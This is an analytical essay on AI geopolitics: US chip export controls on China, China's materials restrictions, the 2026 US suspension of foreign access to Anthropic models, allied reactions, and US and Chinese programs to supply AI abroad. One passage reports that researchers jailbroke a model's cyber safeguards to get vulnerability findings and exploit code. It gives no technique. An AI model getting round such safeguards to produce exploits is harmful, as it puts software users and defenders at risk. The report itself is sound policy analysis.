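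Finally, the rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. Poland and Switzerland, for example, no longer face the caps that the Diffusion Rule would have imposed. The United States has thus moved from a plan to ration chips to most of the world toward narrower controls on Chinese customers and the places that might supply them. This fits the view that another country's gain is most worrying when that country is a rival, though the rivalry also harms the five countries, which are not the main parties to it.

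Suppliers began to react within weeks. On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singaporean unit on the Entity List, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). DayOne, a data center company, then told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with a Megaspeed unit in Malaysia. The unit had rented 18 megawatts of capacity, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). If each H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 18 megawatts could run 12,000 of them, 16 times the new limit. It is not yet clear whether the Chinese customers behind such contracts will lose access or find another supplier.

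Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule contains "contestable" assertions by BIS about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. BIS may have to defend its position in court if it tries to punish companies for contracts that its own 2009 and 2014 opinions seemed to allow.

### What does China withhold?

China cannot withhold better AI chips, because it does not make them. Its strongest position is in materials. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, which goes into radar and some kinds of chips, and refines about 90 percent of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Its restrictions reach several of the kinds of assistance discussed earlier:

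| What China controls | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Materials | Exporters have needed licenses for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for seven rare earths since April 2025 |
| Technology | A government list has restricted exports of some recommendation algorithms since 2020 and banned exports of methods for making rare earth magnets since 2023 |
| Data | Companies need a government security review before they send "important data" abroad |
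| People | The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States |
| Models | Developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish open-weight models that anyone can download |

The United States exempts recommendation algorithms from its November rule as harmless. China added them to its list in 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, so a Chinese company cannot freely sell the algorithm behind its app. It can still rent American chips to run the algorithm.

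China has often restricted exports of materials in response to American export controls. On December 3, 2024, the day after the American restrictions on memory chips took effect, its Ministry of Commerce banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced rules modeled on America's foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. The ministry would have reviewed applications case by case when the export was for use in the most advanced chips or in AI research with potential military uses.

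These October rules never fully applied. Under a truce between Trump and Xi, China suspended them until November 10, 2026, and the ban on the three metals until November 27. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those on it. The exchange is good evidence that China's restrictions mattered to Washington, which suspended an existing export control to get them suspended. Tang still described the truce as fragile in mid-November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures in response to the remote access rule.

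China also has trouble enforcing its export bans. After it banned antimony exports to the United States, American imports of antimony oxides rose sharply from Thailand and Mexico, neither of which had been a major supplier before. Much of the metal may have come from China. Washington suspects that restricted chips reach China through Malaysia in a similar way.

Rare earths are harder to replace in the short term. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. But many countries have rare earth deposits, and China's advantage comes mostly from its refineries. Other countries can build refineries at a higher cost, and a cutoff gives them a reason to start. So *s* is high at first and falls as new suppliers enter the market.

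### How much computing power has China gone without?

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many advanced chips China has, and even the government may not have a full count. The table converts several rough estimates into H200 equivalents. It converts sales figures at $30,000 per chip and counts each of Huawei's best chips as about three-quarters of an H200.

| Source of chips | Estimate | In H200s |
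|---|---|---|
| Sales Nvidia might have made in China in 2025 without controls, according to Jensen Huang | $50 billion | 1,700,000 |
| Huawei's production in 2025, according to the head of BIS | At most 200,000 chips | At most 150,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China in 2024, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; central estimate 140,000 | Roughly 140,000 |
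| Licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 80,000 |

Huang had a commercial reason to give a high figure, and the estimates cover different years. Even if true demand was only half what he claimed, smuggling and Huawei together would have replaced about a third of it. Rentals would add to this. Megaspeed's $13.3 billion over two years averages less than $7 billion a year, and other companies also rented chips to Chinese customers. The controls have therefore probably denied China a large amount of computing power, although much less than an official list of prohibited sales would suggest.

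Chinese chip production may be catching up with demand. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026, three times the American estimate for 2025. Those would equal about 450,000 Nvidia H200s, or well over a year of sales at the rate Nvidia briefly reached under license. But Nvidia's output is growing too, and its newer chips are much faster, so Huawei could triple its production and still fall further behind in total computing power.

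China's government seems willing to accept a chip shortage now in order to build a domestic industry. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese chip designers benefit when their customers cannot buy from Nvidia, whichever government blocks the sales. If domestic chips improve faster as a result, American controls will have reduced China's capability for a few years and increased it afterward.

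### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The best Chinese models are three to nine months behind the best American ones, by most of the estimates discussed earlier. Critics of the controls can point out that this is a small gap after four years of restrictions, and supporters can answer that there might have been no gap without them. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which side is right, because both are guessing at what would have happened without the controls.

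Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if Chinese and American developers had equally good methods but the Chinese developers trained with half the computing power, they would be roughly eight months behind. With a tenth of the computing power, they would be roughly 27 months behind, since it takes a little more than three halvings to make up a factor of ten.

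The observed gap is thus about what one would expect if the leading Chinese developers had roughly half as much effective computing power for training as their American competitors, and much smaller than a tenfold shortage would produce. Chinese developers may have concentrated scarce chips on a few important training runs, rented more chips abroad than anyone has counted, or learned from American models through distillation. The eight-month estimate is uncertain, so the calculation is better at ruling out a very large effect on the best models than at measuring a small one.

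DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave supporters of the controls some of their best evidence when he said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek became famous for doing a lot with few chips, so he had little reason to exaggerate their importance. A chip shortage may also slow the adoption of AI, which tests of the best models do not measure.

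Restricting chip sales to China has had a modest financial cost for the United States so far. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, report that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103 percent in the year to October 2026. That puts it at about $116 billion, with licensed sales to China making up 2 percent. A company loses little revenue by losing one market when customers elsewhere will buy almost every chip it can make.

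Huang's case against the controls concerns their long-term effects. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a "disservice" to the United States. If Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's chips, they may not return to Nvidia even when they can, and Huawei could use its profits at home to compete abroad. Nvidia would gain from the policy he recommended, but his reasoning is plausible, and China's advice to its own companies suggests that its officials share it.

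The chip figures also leave out the risk of retaliation. A week without magnets in Chicago did little harm to the American economy, but a complete cutoff of rare earths would also affect missiles and fighter jets. The United States had to weigh this risk when deciding whether to tighten its controls, and Trump's remark about Lutnick suggests that it did. In the formula, the recipient's decision not to retaliate is part of *r*, what the helper gets in return.

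The case for withholding is therefore stronger for chips than for anything else considered so far, because China cannot yet make enough of them and refusals to sell have kept it from getting many. But this is a case for delaying China, since the controls become less useful each year as Chinese production grows, unless the United States can also keep China from buying the machines that make advanced chips. The most important of these machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and bills in the US Senate would compel both allies to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

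## Why would a country withhold AI from its allies?

In June 2026 the US government cut off all its allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the newest models of the American company Anthropic. A government may withhold AI from an ally because it fears that a rival will get the technology, that someone will misuse it, or that sharing it would mean losing a bargaining tool. It has little reason to do so just to keep an advantage, since an ally's strength can also protect the country that helps it.

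### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that use AI to find and fix security flaws. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had gone to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera.

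Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

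Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

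Anthropic thought this jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If so, China already had what the jailbreak offered, and *s*, the share of the gain that a recipient could not get elsewhere, was zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Officials may have worried more about the next jailbreak, which might unlock abilities that only Mythos had.

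Access came back in stages:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | A few Glasswing members |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Nobody | More than 100 US organizations, once Anthropic had reconnected them |
| July 1 | The general public | The approved US organizations, with foreign partners still waiting |

*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the organizations approved on June 26 included major companies and government agencies. Lutnick's second letter also covered their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A Canadian employee of an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a Canadian company could not.

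On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

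The end of the controls did not restore everyone's access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners. The European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos on July 1 and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

### Why did the order include allies?

Part of the explanation is legal, because the Commerce Department used its power over exports, and export law treats foreigners differently from Americans. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for the order, a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers it "without precedent" to use these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world. The department also treated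 using a model over the internet as an export, although its past opinions suggested otherwise. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

But export law does not require a government to treat all foreigners alike. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, would have placed few limits on chip sales to 18 close allies. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. According to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which cites the New York Post, an American official called the idea "completely illogical" and said the aim was to protect American technology. An exemption would also have been hard to apply at first, because Anthropic would have needed a way to tell British users from other foreigners.

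### Leaks, misuse and bargaining

The risk of leaks can justify withholding help even from a loyal ally. In the earlier example of an alliance, a deal that gave the helper 2 and the ally 5 was worth 3 to the helper. Suppose a rival might obtain the technology through the ally, which would leave the helper worse off by 20. The deal is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 15 percent.

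The chance of a leak grows with the number of users. If each organization has a 1 percent chance of letting a foreign intelligence service use its account in a given year, and these chances are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 200 organizations will do so, and a 63 percent chance with 100 organizations. This is a reason to give fewer organizations access, but it doesn't by itself justify excluding foreign ones, since a hundred American companies may leak as easily as a hundred Canadian ones. American officials can, however, inspect and prosecute companies at home more easily.

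Misuse is a different concern because the harm can come from any user, including an American criminal. An export control does little to prevent it, since Americans can still use the model. But officials took the danger seriously. On the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the best models to "digital nuclear weapons", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*. If misuse was the main concern, one would expect access to return once Anthropic had a better safeguard, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5. Fear of leaks better explains why Mythos 5 went first to a list of approved users.

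There is less evidence that the United States wanted to gain a commercial or bargaining advantage over its allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) presents the restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances, in which the White House asks how partners can help it win the AI race. In late June, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while they still lacked access to the best American models. This timing would be consistent with using access as leverage, but the conditions reported from Lutnick's letters applied to Anthropic and required nothing of allies. The order also hurt an American company's sales, and French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI firms could lose value if their government switched off access like a light.

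The government's quarrel with Anthropic may also have influenced the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But punishment is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners at the government's request.

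A dispute with Britain that autumn is better evidence of a wish to put America first. In late September, the White House asked American developers to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous capabilities. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the administration's reason was that the developers were American and the United States should test their models first. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had withdrawn its request by October 11.

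The request also deprived American developers of useful help. The British institute was one of the testers that had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Such testing is part of *r*, what the helper gets in return.

A government may therefore refuse to help an ally even if it does not see the ally's gain as its own loss. In June, fear of leaks or misuse could have led to the same order even if *h*, the yearly harm from an ally's added capability, was zero or negative. The order affected the allies in the same way whatever the motive.

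### How did allies respond?

Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but also a sign that Washington recognized the dangers of advanced AI. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he urged democracies to work together and promised more funding for France's own AI industry in case they did not. His was the clearest promise of money, though the report gives no amount.

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz likewise wanted close coordination with the United States and said that Europe needed to catch up, according to The National (2026). Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's technology spokesperson, said that any answer to the security concerns should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had announced a package to boost European AI that same month, but had planned it before the order, so the package is evidence of an older worry about dependence. The News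 International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. Such partnerships usually take longer than a week to arrange, so these probably also began before the order.

Canada had received access to Mythos from Anthropic earlier in June. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) describes calls in Canada for middle powers to secure guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". At the summit he told leaders that democracies should also build the world's second most capable AI, a position China now holds. Cohere would benefit if governments took his advice. Japan also lost access, and the head of the Japanese developer Sakana AI attended the summit too.

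Britain mainly asked for its access back, and by October its safety institute could again receive models before release. The United Arab Emirates, a close US partner in AI, wanted a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help develop common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

The order gave governments a strong new argument for sovereign AI, which no foreign government could switch off. But most of their responses were speeches and requests to Washington. France's promise of funding is the main sign that the order changed a national plan, and France might have spent almost as much without it.

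### Why can't most countries build their own?

A country that wanted to replace American models would need far more than a capable AI company. *AI Sovereignty* lists the inputs as specialized chips, electricity, water for cooling, data centers, data and skilled workers. The most advanced systems draw so much power and give off so much heat that older data centers may need major upgrades or replacement. Some inputs also take longer to obtain than others, so a government could buy chips that go out of date while it waits years for a power line.

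Hardly any country makes all of these inputs itself, and even the United States relies on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. The other G7 countries include some of the world's richest, yet they had no model to replace Mythos 5 when they lost access to it.

*AI Sovereignty* compares the problem to military aircraft. A country that buys fighters but cannot design and build them will always rely on a foreign supplier. The paper proposes measuring sovereignty by the share of a country's computing power that comes from its own resources and the share of its frontier models that it developed itself.

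These percentages can mislead a government that cares about what it could still do after a cutoff. Suppose one country has 10 units of computing power and controls all of them, while another has 100 units and controls 40. The first country's sovereignty score is 100 percent and the second's is only 40 percent, but after a cutoff the second would still have four times as much computing power. The second country could raise its score to 100 percent by giving up its foreign suppliers, but that would only make it weaker.

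How easily a country can withhold AI also depends on what its ally relies on. A government can, within an afternoon, cut off access to a model that runs on American computers, as the June order showed. It can refuse to sell an ally more chips, but chips the ally has already installed will usually keep working. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a country has copied onto its own machines.

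Smaller countries could insure themselves more cheaply by using the best American models in normal times and keeping an open-weight model ready on domestic computers. The substitute would be a few months behind the best public models, and further behind in cyber skills. That would be good enough for most offices, but less satisfactory for an agency defending a power grid against attackers with a newer model. Agencies of this kind were the ones that most wanted Mythos.

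### What would a guarantee of access be worth?

Allies cannot build everything themselves, so they have asked for promises of access. At Evian, G7 delegates discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that these partners could be countries or companies. Diplomats argued that access would let G7 members build stronger cyber defenses against rivals such as China. Macron also wanted the countries' security agencies to cooperate directly. The European Union sent a delegation to Washington to prepare a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models.

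Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter of June 26, but the approved organizations were American. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". In July, the administration began deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC reprint. Developers had previously made these decisions. The title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that people outside the administration still poorly understood the trusted-partner program later in the year.

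A promise that one side can withdraw at any time offers little security. Allies would be more secure if breaking the promise hurt the United States. The Netherlands and Japan are in a strong position because American chip companies need their machines. Countries without anything comparable could offer testing, intelligence or a large market, but the United States could more easily do without each of these. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations at Cohere, told Axios that governments planned to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

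### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Countries can also withhold knowledge from their allies, and AI has begun to produce knowledge that is dangerous to publish. In July 2026, Anthropic described how one of its researchers had used Mythos Preview to develop an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The company had told HAWK's designers in June and given advance copies of its research to US government and industry partners before publishing the results.

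Anthropic and OpenAI were more secretive about the weaknesses they later discovered in cryptography that people already use. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

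The stated motive is again to prevent misuse. But an ally that relies on the same cryptography needs to know what is vulnerable. Britain's cybersecurity agency publicly distinguished the secret findings from research that Anthropic had published the week before, which suggests that it knew at least roughly what the secret findings were about.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If a company uses an AI model to find a weakness, a rival with a similar model may find it too, and Chinese developers are usually less than a year behind.

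Secrecy would then give defenders perhaps an extra year, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government networks usually takes several. The extra year helps only if organizations use it to start replacing their cryptography, and organizations in allied countries cannot decide which systems to replace first until someone tells them where the weaknesses are.

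## Why do the United States and China compete to supply AI to other countries?

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies. The same day, it chose 33 groups of companies to receive American diplomats' help in selling their AI abroad. China had founded an international organization for AI cooperation in July, and Chinese developers publish open-weight models. Both governments thus withhold AI from each other while offering it to much of the rest of the world.

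This competition is hard to reconcile with the argument's fifth premise, that the helper gains nothing that outweighs its loss. Most third countries are too weak in AI to threaten either power, and they can offer a supplier several benefits in return.

### What does a supplier gain?

The most obvious gain is money. American companies can export up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 under a deal announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), and the department values these exports at tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 a chip, more than twice the price assumed earlier for an H200, so the figure probably covers newer chips and the servers that contain them.

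A supplier can also influence which technologies and standards other countries use. According to CyberScoop, President Trump's executive order on AI exports aims to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Engineers who have learned to program one country's chips are likely to want more of them.

Some customers provide diplomatic support. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that in June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed an American-led declaration favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Many of these governments may have preferred light regulation anyway, but their signatures help the United States oppose international rules it dislikes. Other customers provide data as part of the exchange, as Zimbabwe agreed to do in its deal with CloudWalk.

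A supplier also gains from customers that find it costly to leave. Suppose a tax office pays an American company $10 million a year for an AI system, and a Chinese company offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost the office $6 million to convert its records and retrain its staff. When the contract comes up for a three-year renewal, the American company can charge up to $12 million a year before switching would save the office money. If the company keeps its price at $10 million, the US government could instead ask for a favor that costs the customer up to $6 million.

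All these gains count toward *r* in the argument's formula, and the loss they have to outweigh is often small. Suppose a sale would add 10 units to a third country's capability, each unit causes the supplier a loss of 0.1 a year, and the effect lasts five years. If the other power would provide nine-tenths of the same capability anyway, refusing avoids a loss of only 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so a return worth 1 would justify the sale. Refusing would also send the customer to a rival, which made refusing the worst choice in the earlier example with three states.

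### What does the American program sell?

Trump created the American AI Exports Program with Executive Order 14320 on July 23, 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited companies to form groups, or consortia, that could each offer a "full-stack" package. Such a package covers five layers:

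1. Chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
2. Systems for preparing and labeling data
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

A customer can buy only some of the layers, but the consortium must be able to provide all five. The Commerce Department also set conditions on who can take part:

- A company based in the United States must lead the consortium.
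- At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American.
- Americans must own at least 51 percent of any company whose closed models are in the package. A foreign open-weight model is acceptable if an American company supports it, unless the developer comes from a "country of concern" such as China.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a country of concern or have majority owners from one.

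The department can relax some of these conditions. It can accept a package with less than 51 percent American hardware, and it can let a "national champion" from the customer's own country provide the main hardware or the models for that country only. For instance, a French developer could supply closed models for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Brazil. Governments that want sovereign AI could therefore buy American chips and still pay their own developers. The rules also apply only to the package, so they would not stop the customer from using a Chinese model on other machines.

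American officials present the approved packages to foreign buyers as options to choose from. The companies selling them may get referrals to federal lenders and faster review of their export license applications, but approval doesn't guarantee a license, a loan or a customer.

Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program by the June deadline, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, called it "a race America has to win". Officials also worried that they had too few staff. The 33 consortia chosen in November include one led by the software company Salesforce. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that combines Salesforce's cloud platform, data management software, AI agents, and models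 from Salesforce and other developers. From November 30, companies could also apply for support with a single deal without offering the full stack.

### Would companies have made these deals anyway?

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticized the program in June, before the Commerce Department had chosen any packages. It argued that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway.

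The US government gains nothing by promoting the sale of Salesforce's software to a Kenyan bank that would have bought it anyway. Suppose 20 of the packages each lead to a contract worth $100 million, but companies would have won 15 of those contracts without the program. The program would seem to have produced $2 billion in exports when it had added only $500 million.

The administration does not seem to have replied publicly, but the program's rules partly address the problem. Companies must identify their foreign competitors in each target market. The Commerce Department also considers an application stronger if American support could sway a buyer choosing between technology from the United States and from a country of concern. But this is only one consideration, and a consortium can win a place on the menu before it has a customer, when nobody can know whether a sale would happen without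 that support.

Applications for single deals make this easier to judge because each has an actual buyer to ask about. They may also attract companies that have almost closed a sale and mainly want a faster license. A week after choosing the 33 consortia, the department announced the Qatar deal without mentioning the program, which suggests that the largest agreements may not depend on it.

### What is Pax Silica?

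The State Department runs Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), it began on December 12, 2025, when the United States signed a declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, then India in February 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine more parties joined on June 25 and that one aim is to reduce dependence on China.

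On November 15, the United States and nine partners signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. They plan working groups on supply chains, AI adoption, industrial hubs and other subjects. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the declaration also aims to prevent unauthorized transfers of technology. Members thus get help with AI partly in return for helping the United States keep it from others. But joining does not guarantee easy access. One day after Singapore signed, Washington added it to the list of countries that need licenses for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion.

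The Pax Silica AI Assistance Project would serve both purposes. Panama's ports and customs agencies would use a platform that verifies where chips, minerals and related goods come from. It would compare cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records, let trusted shipments through faster and flag suspicious ones for inspection. About 3 percent of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). If the pilot works, the State Department wants to extend it to other countries.

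The promised money is modest and partly uncertain. The State Department has proposed up to $50 million for this project and $250 million for a wider Pax Silica Fund. The fund would roughly equal what Ghana reportedly plans to spend on one computing center. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has at least chosen a site in the Philippines, a planned economic zone of 16.2 square kilometers described in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

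American officials disagree, or at least speak differently, about how independent the members should become. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to the Asia Society, and recommended strong partnerships with the United States instead. Yet the Commerce Department's exception for national champions allows a form of sovereign AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily, accuses the members of building an "exclusive small circle". Some commentators quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also saw Pax Silica as a club whose members could control the supply of chips, though they did not necessarily mean this as criticism.

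### What does China offer?

China's official offers focus more on training and on a say in how countries govern AI. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. That September, China published its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which promised ten training programs and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

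China's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after Trump's order on AI exports. It calls for helping developing countries build the power supplies, networks and data centers that AI needs, and it supports open-source development. But it mostly describes what all countries should do and does not commit China to particular spending. China's promise to hold ten seminars was firmer, but small in scale.

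China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. According to Fudan University, Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping later presented it to other national leaders at a summit. Before July 2026, no country had said it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterward, and that the organization was still settling its leadership and rules in August.

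WAICO is independent of the United Nations, and its members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global (2026). Xi presented it as China's answer to the needs of the Global South, mainly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said, "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

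China's clearest gain so far is diplomatic. It now has WAICO, an international organization with 37 members and headquarters in Shanghai, which may later support Chinese technical standards. It is less clear what the members will receive. Brazil and Indonesia joined four months before Washington introduced chip license requirements for them and three other countries, so that rule cannot explain their decision.

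China's most widely used offer is probably its open-weight models, which come from companies rather than an aid program. Researchers at MIT and the AI platform Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Both findings suggest that Chinese models are widely used, although Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and people may download a model without using it.

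The main offers compare roughly as follows:

| What a country may want | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large numbers for customers that can pay and get a license | Small numbers, because China has too few for its own companies |
| Models | Mostly closed models, which the supplier can switch off | Open-weight models, which a customer can copy and keep |
| Training | An optional part of the export packages | Seminars and courses for developing countries |
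| Membership | Pax Silica | WAICO |

An open-weight model also brings China fewer of the gains described above. A hospital in Ethiopia can run one without paying the developer, sending it any data or worrying about losing access. China may still benefit if the hospital's engineers become used to Chinese software and later buy Chinese cloud services or chips. It is unclear how many customers will do so, since they can usually run the same models on Nvidia's chips.

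### What did the United Arab Emirates get and give up?

The United Arab Emirates has worked with both the United States and China. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, once used equipment from Huawei and owned stakes in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that technology sold to G42 would reach China. In December 2023, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

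G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. A year later, the American and Emirati governments announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

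China could not match this. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand small quantities of an older AI chip, probably a few thousand. The American plan was for roughly a hundred times as many chips each year, and better ones. Supporters of the Gulf deals, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, warned that the region would buy from China if the United States refused to sell. This argument was weak for chips at the time, because *s*, the share of the gain that the UAE could not get elsewhere, was close to one. It becomes stronger as Huawei makes more chips.

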